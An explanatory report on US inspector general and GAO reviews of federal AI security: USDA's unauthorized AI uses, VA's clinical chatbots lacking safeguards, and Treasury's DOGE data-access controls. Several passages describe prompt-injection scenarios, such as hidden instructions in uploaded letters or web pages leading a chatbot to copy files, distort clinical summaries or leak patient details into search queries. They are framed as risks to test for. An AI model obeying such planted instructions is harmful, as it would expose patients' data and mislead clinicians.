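The inspectors examined whether the department had implemented cybersecurity controls for its "critical" AI systems, as federal standards require. Working remotely from July 2025 to March 2026, they interviewed staff in the chief information officer's office, read the department's AI policies and security records, and compared them with federal law, OMB's memos, NIST's standards and the department's own regulations. The inspection followed the inspectors general's shared standards for inspections instead of GAO's Yellow Book.

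The inspectors took the 82 uses from the department's 2024 inventory because the department did not publish its 2025 inventory until January 2026. Agencies had to submit the 2024 inventory by December 16, 2024, so the list was almost 17 months old when the report came out. Some of the 82 uses may have ended by then, and the inspectors did not check newer ones.

The inspectors checked authorizations for all 82 AI uses, so that result has no sampling error. To examine high-impact AI, they picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested effects on people's rights, health, safety or access to services. They asked for records showing how the department had decided whether each use was high-impact, and found that officials "had not performed or documented" these reviews as required. It is unclear from this wording whether officials skipped the reviews or did them without keeping records. The eight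 hand-picked uses also can't be used to estimate results for the other 74.

A few months earlier, *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Alvares, 2025) had described a better process, in which the chief AI officer, Alvares himself, reviews every use in the inventory to identify high-impact ones. Without records of these reviews, nobody outside his office can tell whether he carried them out.

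The inspection is also some evidence of the office's independence. Fieldwork began about six months after Phyllis Fong's dismissal and ended after John Walk, the Agriculture Secretary's former adviser, had replaced her. The inspectors still concluded that the department had prioritized using AI over securing it, an awkward finding to publish while the White House is urging agencies to adopt AI faster.

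### Whether 73 uses means 73 systems

The department's rules require every IT system to be authorized before it operates, including cloud services and contractor-provided systems. USDA OIG found that 73 of the 82 AI uses had no authorization and were also missing from the Cyber Security Assessment and Management tool, where the department keeps its security records. Two of the nine authorized uses lacked required documents in the tool. The other seven, about 9% of all 82 uses, had both an authorization and the required documents.

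But the inspectors counted use cases, while an authorization covers a whole system. In its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), OMB told agencies to list both standalone AI and AI embedded in other systems. One system could therefore contain several use cases, and some of the 73 could be running inside systems the department had already authorized.

Some of the AI use cases were probably running in authorized systems. In reply to the inspectors, the department promised to review authorized systems "for the introduction of artificial intelligence". Alvares had already written that the department would spend fiscal year 2026 trying to identify authorized systems that contain AI, which suggests that officials expected to find some. Officials were also still considering how to flag AI in the tracking tool, so inspectors who looked there for a use case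 by name might have missed the system it ran in.

However, the inspectors titled their exhibit on the 82 uses "System ATO Status for Active AI Use Cases", which suggests that they looked for a system authorization behind each use. The department also agreed with the finding, although it had an obvious reason to object if existing authorizations covered many of the 73. But its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because officials hadn't yet worked out which authorized systems contained AI and so couldn't tell whether the finding was wrong.

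In describing their methods, the inspectors don't explain how they matched uses to systems, and their summary uses "AI systems" and "approved AI use cases" interchangeably. The trade news site MeriTalk also mixed the two terms, reporting that 73 "use cases" lacked authorizations and, in the next sentence, that nine "systems" had them.

The safest reading is that the inspectors found no authorization for 73 of the 82 listed uses, and that the number of unauthorized systems is unknown. For example, if 40 of the 73 uses ran inside authorized systems and each of the other 33 ran on its own unauthorized system, the department would have 33 unauthorized AI systems, and 33 of the 82 uses (40%) would lack any authorization, not 73 (89%).

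Even so, an authorization for the surrounding system would be only partly reassuring. For example, an official might have authorized a database of farm loans in 2021, and the vendor might have added an AI assistant in 2024. The original assessor could have checked the logins and the logs, but not whether instructions hidden in a farmer's letter would make the assistant copy out other people's files. Unless someone reassessed the database after the change, the risks the official accepted would not include those from the assistant. For each of the 73 uses, whether anyone has assessed the AI matters more than whether an authorization exists.

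Later inspectors should find this easier to check. On the 2024 inventory form, agencies reported only whether a use had an authorization "for an AI system". For the 2025 inventory, OMB also asked them to name the authorized system, so an inspector can look it up and see whether its last assessment came before or after the AI was added.

### What missing paperwork proves

The inspectors reviewed security controls to see whether the controls complied with the department's regulations. Their listed methods do not include a scan for known flaws, a penetration test or any attempt to hijack an AI tool. They were suitably cautious in concluding that the department's AI "could be vulnerable".

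If no authorization covers a use of AI, no senior official has formally accepted its risk. Probably no assessor has checked its controls either, and the monitoring that should follow an authorization may never have started. These gaps don't prove that the system has a security flaw, such as a weak password or an exposed file. A model that estimates corn yields could be quite safe without an authorization if it runs on a well-protected server. Nor does an authorization rule out serious flaws.

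Missing records can still make an attack worse. If someone hijacks an AI tool, the security team needs to know that the tool exists, which data it can open and who can turn it off. A team that has to find this out during an attack will take longer to stop it.

The department has red-teamed at least some of its AI, though. Alvares described a team of volunteers from various occupations who try to get around a product's safeguards before its release. They found "numerous major and minor issues" that ordinary IT governance and testing had missed, and developers know they need a clean result from the team. Like the Pentagon's testers, the volunteers work for the department that wants to use the product. The department doesn't appear to have published their results or a list of the products they tested.

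The inspectors' findings do not discuss the red team. Comparing the team's test records with the list of 73 would have taken little work and shown which unauthorized uses the team had tried to attack. An unauthorized AI tool that has withstood attacks by determined volunteers may be safer than an authorized one that nobody has tried to break.

The problem was not apparent from the department's general security scores either. USDA announced that it had received its first score of 4 out of 5 in the inspector general's 2025 FISMA audit. That same year, the inspectors began the work in which they found 73 AI uses without authorizations. A department with hundreds of systems can score well overall despite serious gaps in a small group of them. According to USDA OIG's *All Reports*, the score fell to 3 in the 2026 audit, a rating that is ineffective under OMB's criteria, and the auditors made 10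 new recommendations. The published summary does not connect the lower score to AI.

### Self-reporting and shadow AI

The inspectors could not verify that the list of 82 AI uses was complete or accurate. The department compiled it by asking those responsible for AI uses to report them once a year, most recently on September 2, 2025. It had no other source for checking their answers. USDA OIG warned that this can create a "false sense of security".

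Alvares described a slightly stronger process, in which the department asks for updates twice a year, accepts them at any time and has a data official in each part of the department review the entries. These officials can correct a bad entry but will struggle to notice a use that nobody reported.

Unreported uses may include shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without the IT department's formal approval or oversight. For example, an employee might paste loan applications into a personal chatbot account. The applications would then be on the chatbot company's servers under terms the Agriculture Department never agreed to, and the department's security staff would have no log of what the employee had shared. The inspectors treated shadow AI as a risk and did not report finding any.

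The department tries to prevent it. Babbitt (2025), a scientist in the department's plant-protection programme, explains in the slides *Artificial Intelligence at USDA and PPQ* that the network blocks the major AI websites, even their documentation pages. This stops casual use on office computers but not on an employee's own phone. Because of the block, Babbitt's programme relied heavily on outside researchers and vendors to try out generative AI on their own secure networks, where the department's security staff may see much less.

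Vendors can also add AI to software the department already uses, without any employee choosing it. Alvares wrote that the department had too few people to review the terms of such products, did not test their limitations enough and had difficulty finding out which models they used. An employee who didn't know a tool contained AI could leave it out when answering the inventory questions.

An inspector could estimate how much the inventory misses by compiling a second list independently, for instance from purchase records and network logs. Suppose the second list contains 40 AI uses and 20 of them also appear among the inventory's 82. The inventory then caught about half of the uses on the second list. If it caught the same share of all uses, the total is about

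82 × 40 / 20 = 164.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that appearing on one list does not make a use more likely to appear on the other. In practice, a large official purchase probably leaves records and gets reported, while a free tool on one person's laptop does neither, so the true total would be higher than the estimate.

A complete inventory would probably also raise the share of AI uses without authorizations above 89%, because unreported uses are unlikely to have them. Uses that run inside authorized systems would lower the share. The inspectors' evidence isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

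OMB let agencies report common uses collectively in the 2025 inventory, which may make part of this harder to check. Collective reporting covers 20 kinds of use, including searches of the agency's own information. An inspector could not tell from a single entry for search assistants how many offices have one or what information each assistant can open.

### The three missed requirements

The inspectors also checked the department against seven requirements of OMB memo M-25-21. It had met four.

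| Requirement | Deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer | June 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Write a compliance plan | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI strategy | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses | Every year | Yes |
| Update internal policies to address AI | December 29, 2025 | No |
| Write a generative AI policy | December 29, 2025 | No |
| Follow the minimum risk practices for high-impact AI | April 3, 2026 | No |

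The Department of Agriculture had appointed someone and published its plans, strategy and list on time, but it did not meet the requirements that would have changed how staff choose, secure and check AI day to day.

The department has had interim rules on generative AI since October 2023, although Government Executive reported that it had no generative AI policy at all. USDA (2023) applied the rules to all employees and contractors. According to Babbitt's summary, they prohibit generative AI on the department's network without prior written approval. They also call for extra scrutiny of any use that involves personal information or sends data to a system the department has not authorized. By October 2025, a review board had considered more than 30 proposals and let over two dozen proceed to an exploratory phase.

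The department had drafted a permanent regulation and expected to publish it before the end of 2025, but officials told the inspectors that they had not updated or developed any AI policies. Staff had rules to follow, but those rules were more than two years old and did not satisfy OMB. By comparison, *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, by the Interior Department's chief AI officer (McMaster, 2026), set out terms for that entire department.

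The interim rules also leave out what the department calls traditional AI, such as models that classify images or predict yields. The security of those models depends mostly on the general IT rules, some of which were also out of date. USDA OIG's *Administration of USDA's Information Technology Regulations and Policies* (March 2026) found that 10 of 32 IT directives had not kept up with changes in threats, technology and requirements. Missing items included NIST's current catalogue of security controls and recent directives on encryption. Officials said they looked for gaps every year but had not made this a formal process, partly because they lacked staff.

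The evidence for the last missed requirement, on high-impact AI, is less clear. The deadline was April 3, 2026, after the fieldwork had ended in March. The inspectors may have confirmed that the department missed it when they discussed their results with officials on April 23, but they don't say so. They were very likely right, because Alvares had admitted that, until the department hired an outside company to test its AI, he relied on "evidence and testimonials" from the people leading each AI project. In March 2026 the department was still considering that contract and had no date for it.

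### What the department promised

The inspectors made four recommendations. The department agreed with all of them on May 7, 2026, and the inspector general accepted its plans.

| Recommendation | The department's plan | Due in 2026 | Evidence needed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure staff assess which AI uses are high-impact | Require OMB's impact assessment template for every AI use | September 30 | The template and a published regulation |
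| Update policies to cover AI | Review IT policies and decide which need changes | December 31 | Proof of the review and reasons for the decisions |
| Keep the AI inventory current | Add an AI checklist to every IT purchase | June 30 | The checklist |
| Assess risk and decide on authorization before AI goes on the network | Review new and existing systems when AI is added | December 31 | The new process and its impact analysis |

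The first plan goes further than M-25-21, which requires an impact assessment only for high-impact AI. The others are weaker than the recommendations they respond to. The department could complete the second plan by reviewing its policies and deciding that none needs to change. The purchasing checklist should catch AI that the department buys from now on, but it would miss the most likely sources of shadow AI, which are free tools, models that staff build, and features that vendors add to existing software.

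The fourth matters most for security, but the inspectors' summary omits an exception in the department's letter. The department promised a risk assessment "where needed" and only if no other assessment exists, such as a FedRAMP review of a cloud service. If officials apply the exception broadly, the files, instructions and permissions that the department adds to a cloud product could again go unassessed.

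None of the four actions sets a date for authorizing the 73 uses. The department could complete all four while some of the uses keep running without authorization, although its new process might eventually deal with them.

The department's history is a reason to check results as well as documents. In 2021, FISMA auditors found that the department was not updating its IT security policies when federal requirements changed. The department completed the agreed corrections by August 2022, but the March 2026 inspection found similar problems.

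The inspectors' explanation for the missing controls may also be incomplete. They blamed a process that put using AI ahead of securing it, but published little evidence for this. Alvares pointed to limited money and staff in "an austere budget environment". Both explanations could be true. If a staff shortage is a large part of the problem, new templates and checklists will add work for people who were already behind.

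By early December 2026, the dates for the checklist and the regulation on impact assessments had passed, and the department did not appear to have published either. The inspector general's web page for the report lists the four recommendations but does not indicate that the department has completed them. The department has renamed its public list USDA's *Super Intelligence Inventory*, in line with the President's September order, but the files on it date from January. The department may have made changes internally, and its own rules allow a year for final action, until May 2027.

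### How Agriculture compares with other departments

Agriculture's problems look fairly common, since the Homeland Security inspector general found some of the same ones in early 2025. Homeland Security had also appointed a chief AI officer and set up working groups, but the inspector general identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reported a similar weakness in the department's AI inventory, which had no formal process for identifying, reviewing and validating its data. It also reported that the department had limited evidence that its AI complied with federal requirements.

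The Energy Department's inspector general warned in December 2025 that the department had no framework for governing AI across all its sites, MeriTalk reported. Some contractors were assessing their security against outdated requirements. Officials said that security rules often came without enough money and that the chief information officer's authority over individual sites was unclear. The warning came from an annual report on management challenges that drew on earlier audits and investigations, so it is weaker evidence about AI than an inspection of particular uses. A similar report in 2026 listed AI readiness among the Environmental Protection Agency's concerns, according to MeriTalk. At Veterans Affairs, the inspector general found in June 2026 that clinical staff were using AI chat tools without proper oversight.

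Reviews at two other agencies provide less information about AI. In March 2026, GSA OIG's *Unrestricted Summary* (2026) described an audit of the security controls on one unnamed General Services Administration system. DoW OIG's *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), published in July, concerns the Defense Department's information security in general. Neither can show whether those agencies have authorized their AI.

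Agriculture stands out mainly because its inspectors checked every listed use and published a count. The accounts of the other reviews give no comparable figure for authorizations, so Agriculture may be worse than Homeland Security or Energy, or those departments may have similar problems that nobody has counted. Brookings found gaps in risk information across the government, which makes the second explanation plausible, although those gaps concern different paperwork. Inspectors general could settle the question by checking the system named for each use in the 2025 inventories and recording when someone last assessed it with the AI included.

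## The Veterans Affairs inspector general's review of clinical chat tools

Clinicians at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can paste a patient's information into either of two general chatbots, the department's own VA GPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and get back a draft note for the medical record. In 2026 the department's inspector general reported that VA had allowed this without the safeguards it applied to a dedicated note-writing tool. The VA inspectors were more concerned with whether anyone would notice if a chatbot's mistake harmed a patient than with missing authorizations, which the Agriculture inspectors had looked for.

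### How the inspectors worked

The inspector general's healthcare team began its review on October 14, 2025, lost more than three weeks to a government shutdown, and finished analysing its evidence on February 5, 2026. The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in VA's technology office and the Veterans Health Administration, which runs the department's hospitals and clinics.

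The VA inspector general issued a public warning before finishing the review. In a January 15 memo, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the inspector general told the head of the Veterans Health Administration that it had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. VA's chief AI officer and the acting director of a three-person AI institute were running the work through an informal collaboration. Their teams had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chatbots. A VA spokesman replied that clinicians use AI only "as a support tool" and that the appropriate staff always make care decisions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VHA lacks ‘formal mechanism’ for mitigating clinical AI chatbot risks, watchdog says* (2026).

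VA OIG published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, on June 11, 2026. Its most direct evidence of how clinicians used the two chatbots came from an app where staff shared prompts they had written. The inspectors examined all 135 prompts and classified 79 as clinical. Of these, 56 were for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarizing a patient's care and 6 for other purposes.

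The prompts show that staff had adapted the chatbots to clinical work on a site that the chief AI officer's team hosted. They don't show how common this was. People who share prompts are probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues, and a prompt might have produced one note or thousands. VA itself could not measure clinical use. MeriTalk reported that VA had signed up more than 95,000 users for VA GPT, but that total covers all kinds of staff. Some news outlets reported that over 15,000 staff were using the chatbots, but Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) pointed out that this figure isn't in the inspectors' report. It seems to come from adding the active users of two online discussion sites, which would double-count anyone who used both.

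The inspectors took their error rates from a published study of AI-written clinical documentation and did not score any of the chatbots' output themselves. The study found that 1.5% of the AI's output was made up. Of these fabrications, 44% were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

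Low error rates per sentence can add up over a whole note. If the 1.5% applies to each sentence, the chance of a major invention is 0.015 × 0.44, or about 0.7% per sentence. In a note of 30 sentences with independent errors, the chance of at least one major invention is 1 − 0.9934^30, or about 18%. The share of notes affected would be lower if the errors cluster in a few notes. VA's own rate could be higher or lower than the study's because its chatbots, prompts and patients are different.

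The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to review interview transcripts and documents. They all used the same prompts, which colleagues had reviewed, and checked the output against the originals. VA also asked its clinicians to check the chat tools' output, but did not review or standardize their prompts.

### How the high-impact label decided what VA tested

VA's dedicated note-writing tool, Ambient AI Scribe, listens to patient visits and drafts notes. VA classified it as high-impact, treating its output as a principal basis for decisions that affect health, so OMB's minimum practices, including testing before deployment, applied to it. VA did not classify VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, so none of these requirements applied to them, although most of the shared clinical prompts did similar work to the scribe.

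A draft note may influence treatment even though a clinician reads it first. The doctor who saw the patient can correct a mistake from memory, but a specialist who reads the note three months later was not in the room and may rely on it heavily in choosing a treatment. VA could argue that the clinician's review keeps a draft note from being the basis for any decision, but VA labelled the scribe even though a clinician reads its drafts too.

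VA classified 215 of the 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory as high-impact, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, so it was not generally reluctant to use the label. The inventory form had a category for uses that an agency had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, but VA listed none. The inventory therefore contains no sign that officials considered clinical notes and decided against the label. MeriTalk reported that the inventory describes VA GPT as a tool for administrative tasks. A reviewer who saw only that description would have had little reason to object.

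OMB's rules are difficult to apply to a general chatbot because they cover uses of AI, and a general chatbot has many. Few people would want an impact assessment for a chatbot that rewrites emails. VA could have listed drafting clinical notes as a separate use and labelled it high-impact, without giving email rewriting the same label.

VA OIG wrote that the missing label "precluded" the safeguards, which is slightly too strong because an agency is free to test AI that doesn't carry the label. VA's leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access to the chatbots ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. Their concern about testing was reasonable, since the quality of the output depends on the prompt and each clinician can write a different one. But nearly all the shared clinical prompts were for one of two tasks. VA could have chosen the ten best prompts for notes, run each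 on 100 invented visits and had clinicians count the errors in the 1,000 drafts. Staff who used those prompts would then have known roughly how many errors to expect, at least until the model changed.

VA rolled out the scribe more cautiously than VA GPT, which had far more users. About 4,000 staff were using the scribe in its pilot, according to GovCIO's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*. The difference was partly deliberate, since VA's October 2025 strategy, *Building the Future*, called for rapidly expanding access to general-purpose AI tools but piloting scribes first and expanding them only if the pilots succeeded. A clinician without access to the scribe could paste a visit transcript into VA GPT and get the same kind of note without the scribe's extra safeguards.

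The pilots have since gone well enough that VA plans to gradually expand the scribe (Robles, 2026, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*). The inspectors did not compare the scribe's accuracy with the chatbots', so their report doesn't establish that the scribe makes fewer mistakes.

### Whether a chatbot is like a search engine

VA's leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which in a hospital often means the clinician. This approach fits OMB memo M-25-21, which directed agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation, but VA OIG noted that the memo also requires safeguards in proportion to the expected risk.

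The comparison has some merit, since doctors often look things up online and remain responsible for what they sign. VA Library Network's *Intro to genAI and Prompt Engineering* (2025), a set of training slides from October, also told VA staff to check a chatbot's output for accuracy before using it and listed problems to look for, including made-up facts, bias and missing information.

VA OIG called the analogy between chatbots and search engines "flawed". A search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chatbot combines and transforms its sources into new text, such as an entry in a patient's record. At the time of the review, neither chatbot could search the web, and VA GPT's latest information dated from October 2023, according to the training slides.

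The inspectors have the better argument, mainly because a draft note is harder to check than a search result. A doctor who follows a search result can see who wrote the page and when. In a draft note, an invented symptom looks just like a real one. An omission is even harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember the missing detail or go back through the transcript to find it. VA GPT's users reported saving two to three hours a week on average, according to MeriTalk. Thorough checking would use up some of that time, so a busy clinician has a reason to skim.

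### AI-written notes that nobody can trace

Once a clinician copies a chatbot's text into a patient's record, nothing marks it as AI-written. Suppose the chatbot changes "stopped taking warfarin", a blood thinner, to "takes warfarin", and a surgeon later postpones an operation because of it. An investigator could find the false sentence but might not learn that a chatbot wrote it. Even if the clinician remembered using the chatbot, VA would have no way to find other notes it had written from the same prompt.

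The inspectors searched the system in which VA staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence about the chatbots' safety, because the form had no category for AI and whoever filed the warfarin case would probably have called it a medication error. In 2025 the National Center for Patient Safety had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system with VA, to add AI to the list of causes, but no formal decision followed. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

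A useful record of each AI-written note would need several pieces of information, and they differ a lot in how much privacy they cost.

| What to keep | What an investigator could do with it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Find other notes from the same model | Very low |
| The clinician's instructions | See whether the wording caused the error | Low, if kept apart from patient details |
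| The patient information the clinician pasted in | Check the note against its source | High |
| The chatbot's draft | Tell the chatbot's errors from the clinician's | High |
| Who reviewed the draft, and when | Ask what they checked | Low for patients, higher for staff |

The pasted information is the most sensitive part. A transcript of a visit may include remarks about a veteran's marriage or drinking that the doctor deliberately left out of the note. Keeping the transcript creates a second copy of the patient's private information, which an intruder might be able to read in the log even without access to the medical record. The General Services Administration has a milder version of this problem with USAi, its shared AI platform. GSA acknowledges in its privacy assessment that prompts, uploaded files and outputs may all contain information about members of the public.

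VA may already have much of this record for Copilot Chat. The service logs prompts and responses for audits, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, though the controls depend on the customer's subscription. The log still needs a link to the patient's record. VA could add a reference number to each AI-written note to identify the log entry without copying it. It could then delete the full log entries after a set period and keep only the tool, version, reviewer and a code for the prompt.

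Getting clinicians to add the number would be harder. When someone copies text into the medical record system, the system may not detect where it came from, so the clinician would have to declare it. Some would forget, and others might choose not to if they feared blame. VA plans to penalize inappropriate use of the chatbots, which could add to that fear. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended letting staff report AI safety problems voluntarily and with identities hidden.

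Tags would also let VA test whether the chatbots do more harm than good. Reviewers could draw random samples of notes with and without AI text and compare the serious errors in each. This comparison is needed because tired doctors also forget things, and the inspectors had no error rate for notes that people wrote unaided.

### The recommendations and VA's response

The January memo contained no recommendations, but it led to changes before the final report came out. VA gave the patient safety centre a seat on a committee that assesses AI, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the next version of the error-reporting system.

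The final report made three recommendations. The health administration set April 2027 as the target for completing all of them.

| Recommendation | Response | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Review current use of the chatbots, and define permitted clinical uses, oversight and risk controls | Agreed in principle | Write guidance that covers tests, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse |
| Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact AI should be adapted for the chatbots | Agreed | Write guidance on quality checks before and during clinical use |
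| Add AI risks to patient safety programmes, and train staff to report them | Agreed | Develop educational materials and update the reporting systems |

In their first recommendation, the inspectors asked VA to review how staff already use the chatbots. VA agreed only "in principle" and did not explain the qualification. Its plan includes guidance but no such review, so officials could write rules for uses they have never measured.

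The second plan includes most of the safeguards that come with the high-impact label, such as impact assessments and tests before deployment, but VA did not commit to applying the label. Without it, VA could drop a safeguard by changing its own guidance, rather than needing a waiver of OMB's requirement.

The third recommendation would help staff report errors they know involve AI. None of the three explicitly requires VA to tag AI-written text, and VA's plans mention only unspecified "transparency mechanisms". VA could therefore satisfy the inspectors and still be unable to tell which notes a chatbot wrote.

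Some of the people responsible have also left. John Bartrum, who signed the health administration's response in May, resigned soon afterwards, according to FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure*. FedScoop reported in July that John Figueroa had become the health administration's acting head. VA's chief technology and AI officer had announced his departure in March, Bureaucracy Times reported. The summary page for VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* listed all three recommendations as open in July 2026, and VA does not appear to have published the promised guidance since. The target date is a year after OMB's deadline for high-impact AI safeguards, and clinicians can keep using the chatbots in the meantime.

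### What the review leaves open about data security

The inspectors reviewed patient safety and governance, but did not attack either chatbot or test whether it could leak data. They found that VA had authorized both chatbots for patient health information and that clinicians supplied it with their prompts. They did not report who could read the stored prompts, how long VA kept them, or whether one user could access another's files.

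VA may have answered these questions in separate reviews. A VA spokesperson said that all the department's AI systems must complete the same privacy and security reviews as its other technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). The inspectors did not report on those reviews, so their findings neither support nor undermine the claim.

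Hidden instructions in uploaded files were a possible threat even without web search. The VA Library Network slides show that staff could upload up to 20 PDF files at a time to VA GPT and three files a day to Copilot Chat. A referral letter from outside VA could contain text meant to make the chatbot distort its summary, for example by leaving out a diagnosis. A chatbot that only returns text to the clinician can't email the file to an attacker, but a distorted summary could still hurt the patient.

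### Web search in Copilot Chat

After the review, the health administration told the inspectors that it had enabled web search in Copilot Chat. Clinicians can now get more recent information, such as a new drug warning. But web search may also send words from their prompts outside the protected service.

Microsoft says that Copilot Chat turns parts of a prompt into a short query and sends it to the search engine Bing. The query leaves out the user's name and organization, and it doesn't contain the whole prompt unless the prompt is very short. But it can include terms from an uploaded file. If a clinician uploads a veteran's history and asks whether his former employer has a record of asbestos exposure, the query might contain the employer's name and a rare disease, which could be enough to identify a patient in a small town.

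Microsoft treats Copilot Chat's web queries as confidential, doesn't share them with advertisers and doesn't use them to train AI models, but its data protection agreement doesn't cover them. Copilot Chat can comply with HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, if the customer sets it up properly, but that compliance doesn't extend to web queries. These are Microsoft's general terms, and VA may have negotiated different ones.

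VA has not publicly explained how it configured web search, whether it reassessed the privacy risks first, or what it told clinicians to keep out of their prompts. In Microsoft's standard cloud for government customers, web search stays off until an administrator turns it on. If VA uses that cloud, someone chose to turn it on, and an auditor could ask why.

Attackers can also exploit web search, because a web page can contain hidden instructions just as an email can. Testers would need to plant such instructions on a page and see whether they change a clinical summary or make Copilot Chat put patient details into its next search query.

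Testing for accidental leaks would be fairly easy, because administrators can audit the exact queries sent to Bing. Testers could write 500 fictional patient histories, each with a unique invented name, ask the questions clinicians normally ask, and search the logs for the names. If none appeared in 500 independent trials, VA could be 95% confident that names leak in fewer than about 0.6% of similar requests. The testers should also look for combinations of details that identify someone without a name. If the queries reveal patients, VA can turn web search off for clinicians and leave it on for other staff, since Microsoft lets administrators control it by user group.

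## GAO audits of data access at Treasury and six other agencies

In 2026 GAO published two audits of the data access that agencies gave staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's programme to modernize technology and make government more efficient. At the Treasury, auditors compared rules, settings and logs, and traced a file of payment details that a DOGE employee had emailed to another agency without proper encryption. Auditors could not establish how much access DOGE staff had at six other agencies, because those agencies withheld records.

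Both audits examined people's access to computer systems, not an AI product. But an agency that connects an AI assistant to the same data has to control many of the same things, including who can open a file, where the file can be sent and what the logs record.

The Treasury report, GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), does not identify any AI tool that handled the payment data, and neither does GAO's summary of the six-agency audit. Someone could still have used one. Treasury's payment bureau blocked unauthorized software on its laptops, but a person can use a chatbot through a web browser without installing anything. The emailed file also reached staff at another agency, and GAO did not report what they did with it.

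### How GAO tested the Treasury's controls

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes payments, including tax refunds, benefits and salaries, for most federal bodies. In the order creating DOGE, President Trump told agency heads to give its central office "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and IT systems. Two DOGE employees at the Treasury, whom GAO calls employee A and employee B, then got access to the bureau's payment systems.

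Employee A had no account but could ask bureau staff to open a system and show the data on their screens. Employee B had an account and could view, copy and print data in three systems. Employee B joined the Treasury on January 21, 2025, and resigned on February 6.

GAO selected 15 controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue that are critical for managing people with broad access and protecting sensitive information. It dropped one, on security at other work sites, because the bureau couldn't show whether employee B had used its systems from elsewhere.

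For the other 14, the auditors compared what should have happened with what did happen. They read the policies, looked at how the bureau had configured its systems, and interviewed officials. They also examined logs, training records, signed agreements and the bureau's forensic analysis of employee B's laptop. To check permissions, for example, they compared the access managers had approved with the access the account had, then used the logs to see what employee B had done with it.

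| Control area | Fully implemented | Partially implemented | Not implemented | Not applicable | Area rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Partial |
| System integrity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Full |
| Confidentiality | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Substantial |
| Monitoring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Substantial |

An agency can get a good rating from GAO for an area that contains a serious gap, such as the confidentiality gap that allowed the file to be emailed out. GAO defines "substantially implemented" as satisfying at least two-thirds of an area's controls, yet it gave the bureau that rating for confidentiality when the bureau had fully implemented only two of the four controls. GAO seems to have given credit for partial work. Counting each partially implemented control as half gives confidentiality 3 out of 4, monitoring 2.5 out of 3 and access 2 out of 5, which fits all the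 ratings.

### How a payment file left the bureau

In late January 2025, employee A asked a bureau staff member for a spreadsheet of payments by the US Agency for International Development. The spreadsheet listed more than 350 people and what they had received between January 22 and 24. Employee A emailed it to employee B, who sent it without approval to two DOGE staff at the General Services Administration on January 30. The same email contained the spreadsheet's password, so GAO treated the file as unencrypted.

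The bureau's laptops ran a data loss prevention tool meant to stop such leaks. The software looks for sensitive information in outgoing messages and can block them. But because staff send so much payment information to other agencies every day, the bureau had set the tool up mainly to catch personal information going to recipients outside the federal government, and it let the email through. Security staff also reviewed daily reports of outgoing emails that contained personal information, but those reports left out emails to other agencies.

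The bureau found the email only when it examined employee B's laptop after the resignation. The Treasury disclosed the email in court that March, in response to lawsuits over DOGE's access.

Bureau officials judged the disclosure "low risk" because the spreadsheet had no Social Security numbers, addresses or dates of birth. That is a fair judgment about identity theft, and GAO reported no harm to anyone on the list. But officials couldn't document whether the privacy officer had agreed. They had discussed it by phone, and the head of the privacy office had since retired.

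Tighter permissions on the three payment systems would not have prevented the leak. Employee B sent the email a day before getting access to data in any of them, and the spreadsheet came from a different database. A colleague with legitimate access had exported the data on request. Data can leak from an AI project the same way if someone exports a file from a well-protected system and uploads it to a chatbot.

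GAO concluded that employee B broke the rules because the bureau had not implemented all the necessary controls. The evidence for this is strongest for the email tool, since a stricter setting could have blocked the message. Employee B also had not completed the required security training or signed the bureau's IT rules, but this is weaker evidence because people who have done both still send files carelessly.

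### The mistaken permission to change payment data

The bureau also gave employee B permission to create, change and delete data in the Secure Payment System, which agencies use to submit payments, although managers had intended to give read-only access. The requester had switched between "read-only" and "read/write" several times, and the last entry before approval was "read/write". The administrator followed that entry, and nobody was responsible for checking that the account matched what managers meant to approve.

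The bureau corrected the mistake within a day. GAO found no evidence that employee B had changed anything, and the support for that finding is fairly strong. The logs showed no changes. Officials said employee B could not log in until bureau staff provided the login details and gave a guided tour of the system on February 5, four days after the correction. Officials also didn't think employee B had known about the extra permission.

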